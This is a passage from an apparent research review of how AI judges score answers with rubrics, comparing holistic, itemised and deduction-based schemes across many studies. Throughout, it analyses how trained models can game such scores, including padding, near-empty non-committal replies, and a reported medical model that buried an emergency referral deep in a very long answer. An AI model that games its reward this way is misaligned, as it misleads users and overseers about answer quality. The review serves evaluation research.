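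Other parts of the argument carry over less well. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is complete, but a medical answer has no comparable point of completion, so a scale that reserves most of the marks for complete success depends on the judge's idea of completeness. Chen's graders are also experts who can tell real progress from pages of writing, whereas the judges in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiments gave full marks to outlines and to descriptions of derivations that the model hadn't carried out.

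Contestants and models also give up different things to collect easy points. A contestant has a few hours, so working on special cases leaves less time for a solution. A model can often add the easy points to a complete answer, and the main drawback is a longer answer. Harsh marking is also a bigger problem in training than in a contest, because a model can't learn from the scores on a question if every answer gets 0.

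Chen doesn't ask graders to go by their overall impression, either. The traditional scale describes levels of a whole solution, and a formula could reproduce its most important feature by giving 2 points for either half alone and 7 for both. His essay is therefore a stronger objection to adding up points than to giving separate verdicts. The argument about unlisted faults doesn't depend on how a formula combines the verdicts, and it needs evidence that one overall score works in practice.

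### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of getting a language model to reproduce experts' scores:

- **Single rubric.** The judge reads the whole scoring guide in one request and returns one score, which is holistic scoring.
- **List of items.** The judge assesses each required item in a separate request, gives it 0 or 1, and the software adds up the results.
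- **Criteria decomposition.** A language model turns the scoring guide into a hierarchy of criteria and subcriteria. An optimiser then sets their weights using synthetic examples.
- **Metaprompting.** A language model rewrites the rubric in more detail, with explicit rules and examples.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A software tool called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce the judge's error on synthetic examples.

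The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller "mini" versions). They graded material from four sources. PERSUADE is a collection of school essays, of which the researchers used 235. BioTAQ consists of 48 answers to specialised biology questions. TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software interface. HarmBench contains 596 model responses to harmful requests, each scored by how many of three people thought the model had complied.

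The researchers measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', and normalised it to compare results on different scales. Their main finding was that the single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any other method.

That figure mostly measures the benefit of a better judge model. It is weak evidence on whether one score is better than several, because the weaker judges in the comparison also used a single rubric. On HarmBench, the weaker judge was Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, and the reduction was 21 to 25 points. On TwistDNA, it was GPT-4.1 nano, and the largest reduction was 9 points.

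The errors for each method allow a fairer comparison. Dev and colleagues used only one of the two itemised methods on each source:

| Material | Itemised method | Error, single rubric | Error, itemised method | Judges more accurate with the single rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (PERSUADE) | Criteria decomposition | 0.119–0.136 | 0.136–0.180 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Criteria decomposition | 0.098–0.146 | 0.196–0.387 | 5 of 5 |
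| DNA orders (TwistDNA) | List of items | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 | 5 of 5 |
| Biology questions (BioTAQ) | List of items | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 | 2 of 5 |

Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every judge, although for GPT-4.1 on the essays the difference was only 0.002. But the method also used a language model to write the subcriteria and synthetic examples to set the weights. Dev and colleagues suspect that the result fitted those examples too closely, so splitting the rubric may not have caused the errors. HarmBench was also an odd choice for splitting, since its human graders had answered a single yes-or-no question.

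The list of items worked better for three of the five judges on the biology questions, where experts had already specified 1 to 22 required points per answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, perhaps because larger models can keep track of many requirements at once. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric by default, but suggest trying a list when the judge is small or there are many criteria.

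More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. For most judges, metaprompting did about as well as the single rubric on the essays, but on HarmBench it raised every judge's error to at least 0.436. So a designer who asks a language model to improve a rubric should test the new version before using it.

The report is good evidence that a single score can be accurate on ordinary answers, at least with judges from that generation. It doesn't test resistance to gaming. The students weren't writing for a language model, and the agents weren't training on the judge's scores. Some HarmBench responses came from successful attempts to get round safeguards, but these targeted the model that answered, not the judge. A single rubric could have the lowest error on all four sources and still reward padding once a model trains on its scores.

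### Essays scored as a whole and by trait

A larger study of student essays also seems to favour a single score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Each essay has one overall score in ASAP 2.0, six trait scores, such as cohesion and grammar, in ELLIPSE, and three trait scores in DREsS.

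Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with human scores on all three. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, and the model reached 0.601 for the overall scores. For the trait scores, it averaged at most 0.321 on ELLIPSE and 0.414 on DREsS.

But the researchers didn't score the same essays in both ways. The essay collections differ in their writers, human raters and scales, and any of these could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues used the same essays for both methods. On ASAP 2.0, separate trait scores predicted the human overall score at least as well as a single rating did, although the two methods performed almost equally for this Llama model. Kucia and colleagues' result shows that some traits are hard for AI judges to score, but it doesn't show that asking for an overall score makes them more accurate.

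The trait scores also show where the model and human raters disagree. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human scores was 0.566 for cohesion but only 0.203 for grammar, where it marked essays about one point too low on a five-point scale. This harshness was consistent enough to detect with as few as five essays. The researchers suggest measuring such offsets on a small set of human scores and correcting for them. With one overall score, a designer could correct the average but wouldn't know that grammar was the cause.

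For the overall score, replacing a bare scale with the full rubric raised the same model's agreement from 0.533 to 0.601. For the trait scores, the model did better when given only the names of the traits. On ELLIPSE, adding the full descriptions lowered its agreement from 0.321 to 0.235, though some of the weaker models didn't show this pattern. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

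In ASAP 2.0, essay length had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores but only 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's, so a judge that gives one overall score doesn't necessarily favour length more than people do. Kucia and colleagues also conclude that the model kept more closely to the rubric's content criteria. The correlation can't establish that, because random errors in the model's scores would also weaken it. On ELLIPSE, the model's scores depended more on length than the human scores did (0.33 against 0.18). Neither dataset tests deliberate padding, because none of the students had padded an essay to please the model.

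### Scores that train or select answers

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a judge's scores shape later answers. One experiment compared a judge that reads the whole rubric at once with a judge that gets each criterion in a separate request. Both returned a verdict for every criterion, so the experiment compared two kinds of itemised scoring. It is still relevant to the case for a holistic judge, which also has to consider the whole rubric at once.

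The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four sets of medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 comparisons. Training with a judge that read the whole rubric at once produced the better model in only six comparisons. Its largest advantage was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its largest disadvantage was 0.039.

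The whole-rubric judge also produced more tied pairs of answers in seven of eight settings, and more groups in which every answer got the same score in all eight. If eight answers to a question get six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the scores can't be used to tell which answer is better in more than half of the pairs.

Reading all the criteria at once also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Rao and Callison-Burch had found no consistent difference in accuracy between the two procedures, but their judges were newer and far more capable.

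A related experiment kept the criteria separate but replaced yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings led to the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. They probably helped by separating answers that yes-or-no verdicts would have tied, since they didn't consistently make the judge more accurate. This supports using graded scores, which a holistic judge can also provide.

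Zhang and colleagues used one overall score in beam search, a method in which a model writes an answer in stages. At each stage, the model produces several continuations, and a judge with the rubric scores each from 0 to 100 for how promising it looks. The model then continues from the highest-scoring ones. With the largest search, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on scientific questions rose from 36.5 to between 46.3 and 48.9, depending on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on the same questions without search, and search never improved its score.

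An overall score can therefore guide a model towards better answers, but not every time. The experiment had no itemised judge for comparison. The final grader also used a rubric, so the results can't show whether the overall scores reflected faults that that rubric left out.

Gunjal and colleagues give more direct evidence for holistic scoring. Their models learned best from one overall rating based on the same rubrics that the itemised judge used. Neither study measured how the models' answers changed on qualities outside the rubrics.

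### The order and labels of a scale

A judge that rates from 1 to 5 is also choosing from a list, and the order of the list affects its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open-weight judges and a prompt that describes each score level on its own line. They put the levels in ten different orders, with each level appearing twice in every position. A judge influenced only by the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

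Most of the judges departed from this, in different directions. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout.

The researchers then ranked four competing answers to each prompt twice, once using scores from the normal 1 to 5 order and once using the average scores from all ten orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the material. The highest figures came from summaries that the judges scored on one quality at a time. On the two benchmarks with a single overall score, the range was 15% to 36%.

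A preference for certain positions probably isn't the only cause. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no such preference, yet its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Four answers scored on a five-point scale will often tie for first place, and averaging ten scores can break the tie. Whatever the cause, a developer who keeps only the best answer is making a choice that depends on a detail of the prompt unrelated to quality.

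Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders improved agreement with human scores in eight of 12 cases, and three orders were enough for about 70% of the total improvement. Averaging requires one request per order, which offsets some of the efficiency of using a single score.

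Itemised scoring has a similar weakness when the judge reads several criteria together. Xu and colleagues changed the order of the criteria and found that the order affected scores for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. In the worst case, moving a criterion shifted its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each criterion in a separate request avoids this problem, because there is no list to reorder.

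The names and order of a rubric's levels also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals and left the descriptions alone. GPT-4o changed 16% to 23% of its scores. Reversing the order of the levels changed 20% to 24% of them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B was less stable, changing up to 46% of its scores when the order was reversed.

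Most of these changes were small. GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.16 to 0.29 points on average, and their correlation with human scores hardly changed. Such shifts matter little for an average over thousands of answers, but they can change which of two similar answers wins.

Scored sample answers had a stronger effect. When the prompt included an example scored 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the new answer the same score as the example. Adding an example scored 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores across the judges, but it also brought the scores closest to human ones. If the prompt includes an example, the researchers recommend one with full marks. For the shop, that would mean showing the judge a correct reply rather than a mediocre one marked "3".

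Both studies adapted a prompt that instructs the judge to grade "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". This wording is meant to make scores consistent, but it also discourages the judge from penalising faults outside the rubric. Getting the judge to penalise those faults was the main reason for wanting an overall judgement. A designer who wants that benefit has to tell the judge that it may go beyond the rubric, and accept that its scores will be harder to predict.

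### What the judge has to know

A judge can mark down an unlisted fault only if it recognises the fault. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Four open models recommended treatments for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then rated the recommendations on seven clinical questions. In one condition, they had a rubric for each patient, based on American guidelines and checked by three senior diabetes specialists, and in the other they had no rubric.

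Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 out of 100 on every question. With it, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, so recommendations that had looked fairly good in fact lacked much of what the specialists required. Telling the raters to be strict rather than lenient had far less effect than the rubric, lowering scores by only about 2 points across both conditions.

The researchers also deliberately varied the quality of the recommendations. Some came from models that had reference documents, and others from models that had only the patient's details. The raters scored the first group higher in both conditions, but the gap was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large when they had the rubric.

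This result doesn't count directly against holistic scoring, because the two conditions differed in more than the rubric. Raters with the rubric scored each required element, and a formula combined those scores, while raters without it gave one overall score from 0 to 100. The wider gap could come from the rubric, from the separate scores or from both. Part of the gap also reflects a greater spread of scores in general, since the middle half of the scores covered a range 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide with the rubric. A third condition, in which raters read the rubric and gave one overall score, would have helped separate these explanations.

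Baek and colleagues conclude that judging without a rubric can't replace judging with one when the right answer depends on the particular patient or on local rules the model may not know. The shop's returns policy is one such rule.

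## The case for deducting points from full marks

A holistic judge decides for itself how many points Answer B's invented window should cost. Point-deduction scoring fixes the price of each fault in advance. As a formula,

$$D(x) = \max\Big(0,\; T - \sum_j d_j\, n_j(x)\Big),$$

where $T$ is full marks, $d_j$ is the deduction for fault $j$, and $n_j(x)$ is the number of times the judge finds that fault in answer $x$.

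The main argument for this format is that it doesn't reward padding. Extra text can supply something that was missing, but once the answer contains everything the list requires, another sentence can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Suppose each extra sentence in a reply to the shop's customer has a 2% chance of misstating the policy, which carries a 6-point deduction. Ten extra sentences then lower the score by 1.2 points on average. Under the shop's five presence-based criteria, the same ten sentences would lose no points, and one might happen to earn a point.

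In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, length and errors rose together, so a deduction for each false claim would have taken more points from the longer answers. The deduction has to depend on the number of false claims rather than their share of the text, because a writer can always lower the share by adding correct filler.

Rubric writers also need less foresight to set deductions than to list required facts. One entry, "6 points off for each false statement about the policy", covers a 60-day window, a 90-day window and an invented restocking fee. An itemised rubric can include "makes no false statement", but an answer loses the same points on that criterion for one false statement as for ten.

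### The shop's replies, marked down from ten

Suppose the shop starts every reply at 10 points. It takes off 6 for each false statement about its policy and 1 if the reply offers no next step. It later adds a deduction of 6 if the reply gives no decision.

| | Answer A (curt, right) | Answer B (courteous, wrong) | Answer C (courteous, undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False policy statement | 0 | −6 | 0 |
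| No next step | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **9** | **4** | **10** |
| No decision (added later) | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| **New score** | **9** | **4** | **4** |

Answer A came last on the five presence-based criteria and is now well ahead of Answer B. But under the first version of the rules, Answer C scores highest, even though it tells the customer nothing. It makes almost no claims that could be false, and its referral to the support team counts as a next step. This format therefore has its own loophole, because saying nothing is the safest way to answer when only faults affect the score.

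The added deduction lowers Answer C to 4, level with Answer B, but it also encourages guessing. A writer who doesn't know the policy loses 6 points by staying vague and the same 6 points by guessing wrong, so there is no reason not to guess. More generally, let a missing decision cost $o$ points and a false one cost $f$. A guess that has probability $q$ of being right costs $(1-q)f$ on average, so it pays whenever

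$$q > 1 - \frac{o}{f}.$$

If the shop took off only 3 points for a missing decision, guessing would raise the expected score only when the writer was more likely right than wrong. Answer C would then score 7. Whether that is too generous depends on how much worse a wasted trip is than an unhelpful reply.

Taking 6 points off for a missing decision has the same effect as giving 6 points for including one, so it rewards whatever the judge accepts as a decision. Protection against padding comes from the deductions for false statements, not from starting at ten. A scheme that mostly penalises omissions therefore works like a checklist that awards points for what is present.

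Answer B's score also depends on how the judge counts errors. The reply gives a 60-day window, tells the customer to return the headphones and promises a refund. A judge that counted these as three false statements would deduct 18 points and leave the reply with 0. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, proposes judging follow-on errors against the candidate's own earlier decision. If the window were 60 days, the customer could return the headphones, so under this rule only the window counts as an error and the reply keeps its 4 points.

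### Credit for an empty answer

An itemised rubric has the same loophole if it gives credit for avoiding faults, as the weighted sum with negative weights does. With $P$ for the total of the positive weights, $N$ for the combined size of the negative ones, and $S$ for the weights of an answer's merits minus those of its faults, that sum is

$$R = \frac{N + S}{P + N}.$$

An empty answer has neither merits nor faults, so $S = 0$. If negative weights make up 4 of a rubric's 10 points, the empty answer scores 0.4. The effect would have been small in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, where absence-based criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight.

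HealthBench uses a different rule. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and a response collects the points of every criterion whose description it fits, including negative points for faults. The benchmark then divides by the positive points alone:

$$H = \frac{S}{P}.$$

On the same rubric, an empty answer now scores $0/6 = 0$. A response that loses more points than it earns gets a negative score. HealthBench limits only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

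Although the two rules give different figures, they rank the answers to any one question in the same order, because $R = 0.4 + 0.6H$ with these weights. The difference matters when a developer averages over many questions or reads the score as a percentage. A chatbot that returned only blank replies would get 40% under the first rule and 0% under HealthBench's. The choice matters much less in training methods that compare several answers to the same question and rescale their scores, because adding 0.4 to every score doesn't change how the answers compare.

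A blank reply can also win under HealthBench's rule. Suppose an attempt earns 2 of the 6 positive points but contains the fault worth 4. It scores 0.2 under the first rule and −0.33 under HealthBench's, and a blank reply beats it under both. To discourage blank replies, a designer has to set the negative weights so that a reasonable attempt usually gains more than it loses, because changing the denominator won't solve the problem.

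### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have scored translations by their errors for more than a decade. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014, an annotator marks each error and gives it a category, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. *RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) reports that the original weighting deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 25 for a critical one and nothing for a neutral remark. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, uses a simpler version without the critical level. A sentence's score is the sum of its deductions, down to a limit of −25. One major and two minor errors give −7, and a perfect translation scores 0.

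The usual alternative was an overall rating, often from 0 to 100. Critics considered a single number for a sentence subjective and unreliable, whereas an MQM score comes with the errors that explain it. Kim summarises early results with model judges, which gave some support to both methods. When GPT-4 gave overall ratings using a reference translation, it was more accurate than the best automatic measures at WMT in 2022, though such ratings tended to be multiples of five. EAPrompt, a 2024 method in which the judge first identifies errors and then counts them by severity, beat those overall ratings both on single sentences and in comparing whole translation systems. AutoMQM, which also marks errors, did very well at comparing systems but needed extra training to match the best measures on single sentences.

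Judges that look for errors can also report errors that don't exist. Kim tested GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that asks a language model for MQM errors, on 1,000 translations. Professional evaluators had found no errors in half of them, and a script had replaced a phrase with unrelated words in the other half. GPT-4o recognised none of the sound translations as error-free and gave 49.8% of them a major error. The test highlights the passage to be classified, which may have suggested that something was wrong. Kim suspects another cause, that the prompt didn't offer "no error" as a severity.

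Kim's own version, Rubric-MQM, keeps the categories but replaces the severity labels with a score out of 100 for each error, based on a written scale. On the same 1,000 translations, the share of correct severity verdicts rose from 49.9% to 67.4%. The judge still identified nearly all the damaged sentences, but only about a third of the sound ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer judges may do better.

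Kim also compared the scores with people's overall ratings of 884 Chinese-to-English reference translations. The correlation was 0.351 for Rubric-MQM with GPT-4o-mini and 0.099 for GEMBA-MQM. MQM scores from human annotators reached only 0.16, so even human error counts and overall ratings barely agreed on single sentences. These translations were high quality, so there was little variation for either method to detect. Because the comparison used overall ratings as the standard, it can't show which method is more accurate.

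The version with the correlation of 0.351 averages the severity scores of a sentence's errors. This would be a serious loophole in training, because adding a trivial error can reduce the deduction. If a translation has one error of severity 80, adding another of severity 10 lowers the average to 45. Kim also tried summing the scores, which gave the best rank correlation with GPT-4o (0.352). The sum is the better choice for a designer who wants deductions to discourage padding.

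### Teaching videos that start at 4.0

*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for AI systems that make teaching videos. Each system received a topic and a description of the learner and had to produce a complete video without human help. A judge built on Gemini 3 Flash scored the videos on content accuracy, teaching logic, adaptation to the learner, and engagement. One of the judge's three agents watched the video and took structured notes, a second scored accuracy and logic from those notes, and a third watched the video again and scored adaptation and engagement.

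Each quality starts at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. The main rules for content accuracy are:

| Finding | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| Critical factual error | −0.3 each, up to −2.0 in total |
| Minor slip, such as a typo | −0.2 each, up to −2.0 in total |
| Missing content | −0.5, −1.0 or −1.5 |
| Shallow explanation | −0.5, −1.5 or −2.0 |
| Content that doesn't match the title | −0.5, −2.0 or −4.0 |
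| Bonus for each of five strengths, such as sustained depth | +0.2 each, up to +1.0 in total |

These rules largely close the empty-answer loophole. A near-empty video loses 1.5 points for missing content and, if it only lists its topics, another 2.0 for lack of depth, which takes it to the bottom of the scale. Some teams submitted placeholder or off-topic videos, and these scored close to 1 on every quality.

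The cap creates a different problem because errors stop lowering the score once deductions reach it. Six critical errors deduct 1.8 points, the seventh deducts the remaining 0.2, and any more deduct nothing. MQM's limit of −25 has the same effect from the sixth major error in a sentence. A cap keeps one disastrous item from dominating an average, but a system likely to reach it has no incentive to avoid more errors of the same kind.

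Bonuses weaken the argument about padding, because one of them rewards content that goes beyond the stated scope. None of the bonuses requires the facts to be right, so a video with three critical errors and all five bonuses scores 4.1 for accuracy, while one with no errors and no bonuses scores 4.0. Nearly every video from the ten best systems received the bonus for explaining concepts instead of only calculating. Across the competition, the average accuracy score was 4.31, even though about one video in six contained a critical factual error.

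The judge's scores separated the weak entries from the rest but ranked the best ones poorly. Crowd workers compared videos from the judge's ten top-scoring systems, and the rank correlation between their preferences and the judge's scores was −0.17. The judge's top two systems came eighth and tenth with the crowd. The judge ranked the crowd's favourite fourth, though it also won the final vote of an expert panel. Lin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a ceiling effect. The ten systems' average scores all lay between 4.47 and 4.66, so tiny differences determined their order. A high baseline makes a ceiling likely, because once a video has few listed faults, only the bonuses can distinguish a good video from an excellent one.

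A correlation among ten systems that the judge had selected is weak evidence of how accurately it scored all 77 entrants. But the judge also disagreed with people about a system that scored much lower. The organisers had entered a simple search tool that returned existing videos made by people. The judge gave these videos 2.12 for accuracy, mostly because they missed part of the requested topic, but crowd workers preferred them to the second-placed system's videos in six of nine comparisons. Nine comparisons aren't many, but the judge may have deducted more for missing content than viewers would have.

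### Grading code by repairing it

A judge can correct the work and deduct points for the corrections, instead of looking up a set deduction for each fault. *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (Memon and Mohamed, 2025) calls this Reverse grading and tests it on short Java exercises for beginners. GPT-4 first repaired the program and explained each change. It then classified the changes as minor or major and used them to decide how many points to subtract from 10. In the paper's Direct method, GPT-4 applied the rubric to the unrepaired program and scored its syntax, logic, output and style.

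Another model, Gemini Flash 2.0, wrote the programs in imitation of students at three levels. Human teaching assistants graded them as well. The researchers also tried both methods on a 100-point scale, then converted the results back to 10 points. The average scores were:

| | Poor programs | Moderate programs | Good programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10-point scale | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
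| Reverse, 10-point scale | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| Direct, 100-point scale | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Reverse, 100-point scale | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

In Memon and Mohamed's figures, Reverse grading was further from the assistants' average than Direct grading at every level and on both scales, and it was always too generous, by between 1.05 and 3.47 points. This contradicts their conclusion that Reverse grading agrees well with the assistants on moderate and good programs, and that on the 100-point scale it often came within half a point on average. Averages can hide errors in opposite directions, so Direct grading may be less accurate on individual programs than it looks. Even so, Reverse grading's average error per program can't be smaller than the gap between its average and the assistants'.

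The method is probably generous partly because the size of a repair depends on who makes it. A skilled programmer can fix a hopeless program by changing a few lines, which makes the fault look small. In Answer B, changing "60" to "30" is a one-word repair, but the packing instructions that follow would then no longer make sense. The method also sometimes missed repeated mistakes. It should handle an empty answer well, though, because repairing a blank program means writing all of it.

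### Faults that cost nothing

A deduction depends on the judge noticing the fault. In a presence-based scheme, a judge that overlooks part of an answer will often withhold a point. In a deduction scheme, a judge that overlooks a fault leaves the point in place, so careless judging raises scores.

Recent judges still overlook many flaws. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 224 exam answers by high-school mathematics students, along with step-by-step rubrics. The best judge was wrong by 2 points or more on 26.3% of the answers and the worst on 48.7%. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, no mark differed by as much as 2 points. The paper also examined 64 of the large errors by Gemini 3 Pro. In 26 cases the judge had misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, and in 20 it had been too lenient about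 gaps in the logic. Most of the other cases involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. These judges were adding up marks for steps, but a judge that deducts from full marks would also have to notice a gap and treat it as an error.

Adding an instruction to check the work before scoring raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. The same judge made large errors on only 12.8% of imitation student answers written by language models. Memon and Mohamed also used imitation programs, so their results may make both of their methods look better than they are.

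Judges also disagree with people about how serious a fault is. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate assistants. The two groups of assistants gave the same grade for the quality of a solution 86.67% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67.33% of the time. The model marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. It also often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily, probably because the line between "major" and "minor" is partly subjective. In MQM, a minor error loses 1 point and a major error loses 5.

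The objection about unlisted faults also applies here. If the shop's only deduction were for a missing next step, Answer B would score 10. The shop could add a general entry, such as "up to 6 points off for any other serious fault", but then the judge would decide what counts as serious and how many points to deduct, as in holistic scoring.

### Judges told to assume flaws

A designer who worries that the judge will miss faults may tell it to assume they exist. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction with six models on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles. The strict prompt told the judge to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence. In another condition, a strict judge and a lenient one exchanged scores and reasons over several rounds, and the researchers averaged their final scores. All the judges gave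 ratings from 1 to 5, so the study tests the instruction to assume faults, not a deduction formula.

| | Average score, essays | Error, essays | Average score, summaries | Error, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | – | 4.285 | – |
| Ordinary judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 3.935 | 0.682 |
| Strict judge | 2.733 | 0.973 | 3.672 | 0.884 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.900 | 0.935 | 3.831 | 0.813 |

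The error is the root mean squared difference from the human scores, which gives large differences extra weight. The ordinary judges were already slightly harsher than people, and the strict prompt moved their scores much further from the human ones. On summaries, the comparison probably understates the effect of strictness, because the ordinary prompt there also described the judge as strict.

The strict prompt hardly changed the order of the texts. The rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.504 to 0.499 on essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 on summaries. Judges that assumed flaws were harsher but no better at telling strong work from weak. A designer who only needs a ranking could ignore the lower scores or correct them with a small set of human scores. With a fixed pass mark, judges using the strict prompt would fail work that people would have passed.

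Adding a lenient judge didn't cancel the harshness. After the debate, the average essay score was still far below the ordinary judge's, and the correlation with human scores had dropped to 0.424. When two judges with neutral prompts held the same kind of debate, their average was 3.249, so the unequal roles caused most of the drop in scores.

### No direct test on answers written to game the score

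The case for deductions is mainly a prediction about how writers and models will behave once they have an incentive to score well. No published study seems to have tested it directly by having the same judges grade answers written to game the score twice, once holistically and once by deduction.

Research on proof grading comes fairly close. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors in them, such as a lemma used without justification. Each error matched a specific loss of points in the marking scheme. Like Answer B, the resulting 48 proofs look complete but fail at a particular point. Two experts graded the proofs, and their agreement had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely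 as the experts agreed with each other.

However, the study compares judges that have a reference solution and a marking scheme with judges that have neither, not two ways of scoring. The people who planted the errors were also testing whether judges could find them, not looking for ways to raise the score. The best method in the study returns a single mark out of 7. A model writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair each one is, giving more attention to the promising ones. This improved agreement with the experts by 26.4% over an earlier grader, which suggests that a judge can become more accurate without itemising its deductions.

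Li and colleagues' role-playing experiment did apply deductions to answers that a model had edited to exploit the criteria, but nobody scored the same dialogues holistically. The Teaching Monster teams could also adapt to a deduction scheme, because they received the judge's feedback during a warm-up phase. Lin and colleagues don't report how much of the later improvement, if any, came from learning the judge's tendencies.

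A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with holistic scores and one with deductions, and have people read their answers. If the argument for deductions is right, the model trained with deductions should write shorter answers with fewer false claims. The readers would also need to count how many of that model's answers resemble Answer C.

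## How adding up points lets padding pay for serious failures

When a rubric adds or deducts points to reach a total, a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. Measurement researchers call this compensation. This is why Answer C, which decides nothing, came first under the shop's rewritten rubric, with three points to Answer A's two. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness in training, where good results on additional criteria can offset failures on essential ones.

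The shop could give the decision more weight. If the decision is worth $w$ points and the other four criteria one point each, Answer A scores $1 + w$ and Answer C scores 3, so A wins once $w$ is above 2. To guarantee that a reply with the right decision beats any reply without it, $w$ has to exceed 4, the total of the other criteria. With 29 minor criteria, $w$ would have to exceed 29, and it would have to rise again with each criterion added.

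Aich and colleagues measure how cheap a serious failure is. Their failure score retention is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others:

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \max_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of criteria that most of the simulated experts call essential, and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails one essential criterion keeps $1 - 1/10$, or 90%, of the score. With twenty, it keeps 95%, which is also the average across the 60 expert-written rubrics in the study.

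The figure can be high even if the expert chose sensible weights, because the formula uses the weight of the lightest essential criterion, which in a long rubric is a small share of the total. The formula also uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for rules that cap the score after a serious failure. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such rules.

### Medical answers that bury the decision

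*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether a model exploits compensation during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, most with about 30 criteria each, and combined the verdicts by a weighted sum. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the benchmark's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

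Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 appears only after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

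The researchers explain this by how hard it is to earn points on each criterion. A correct decision about urgency can earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder takes almost no effort. A model that maximises its expected score therefore has no reason to work on the hard criterion first.

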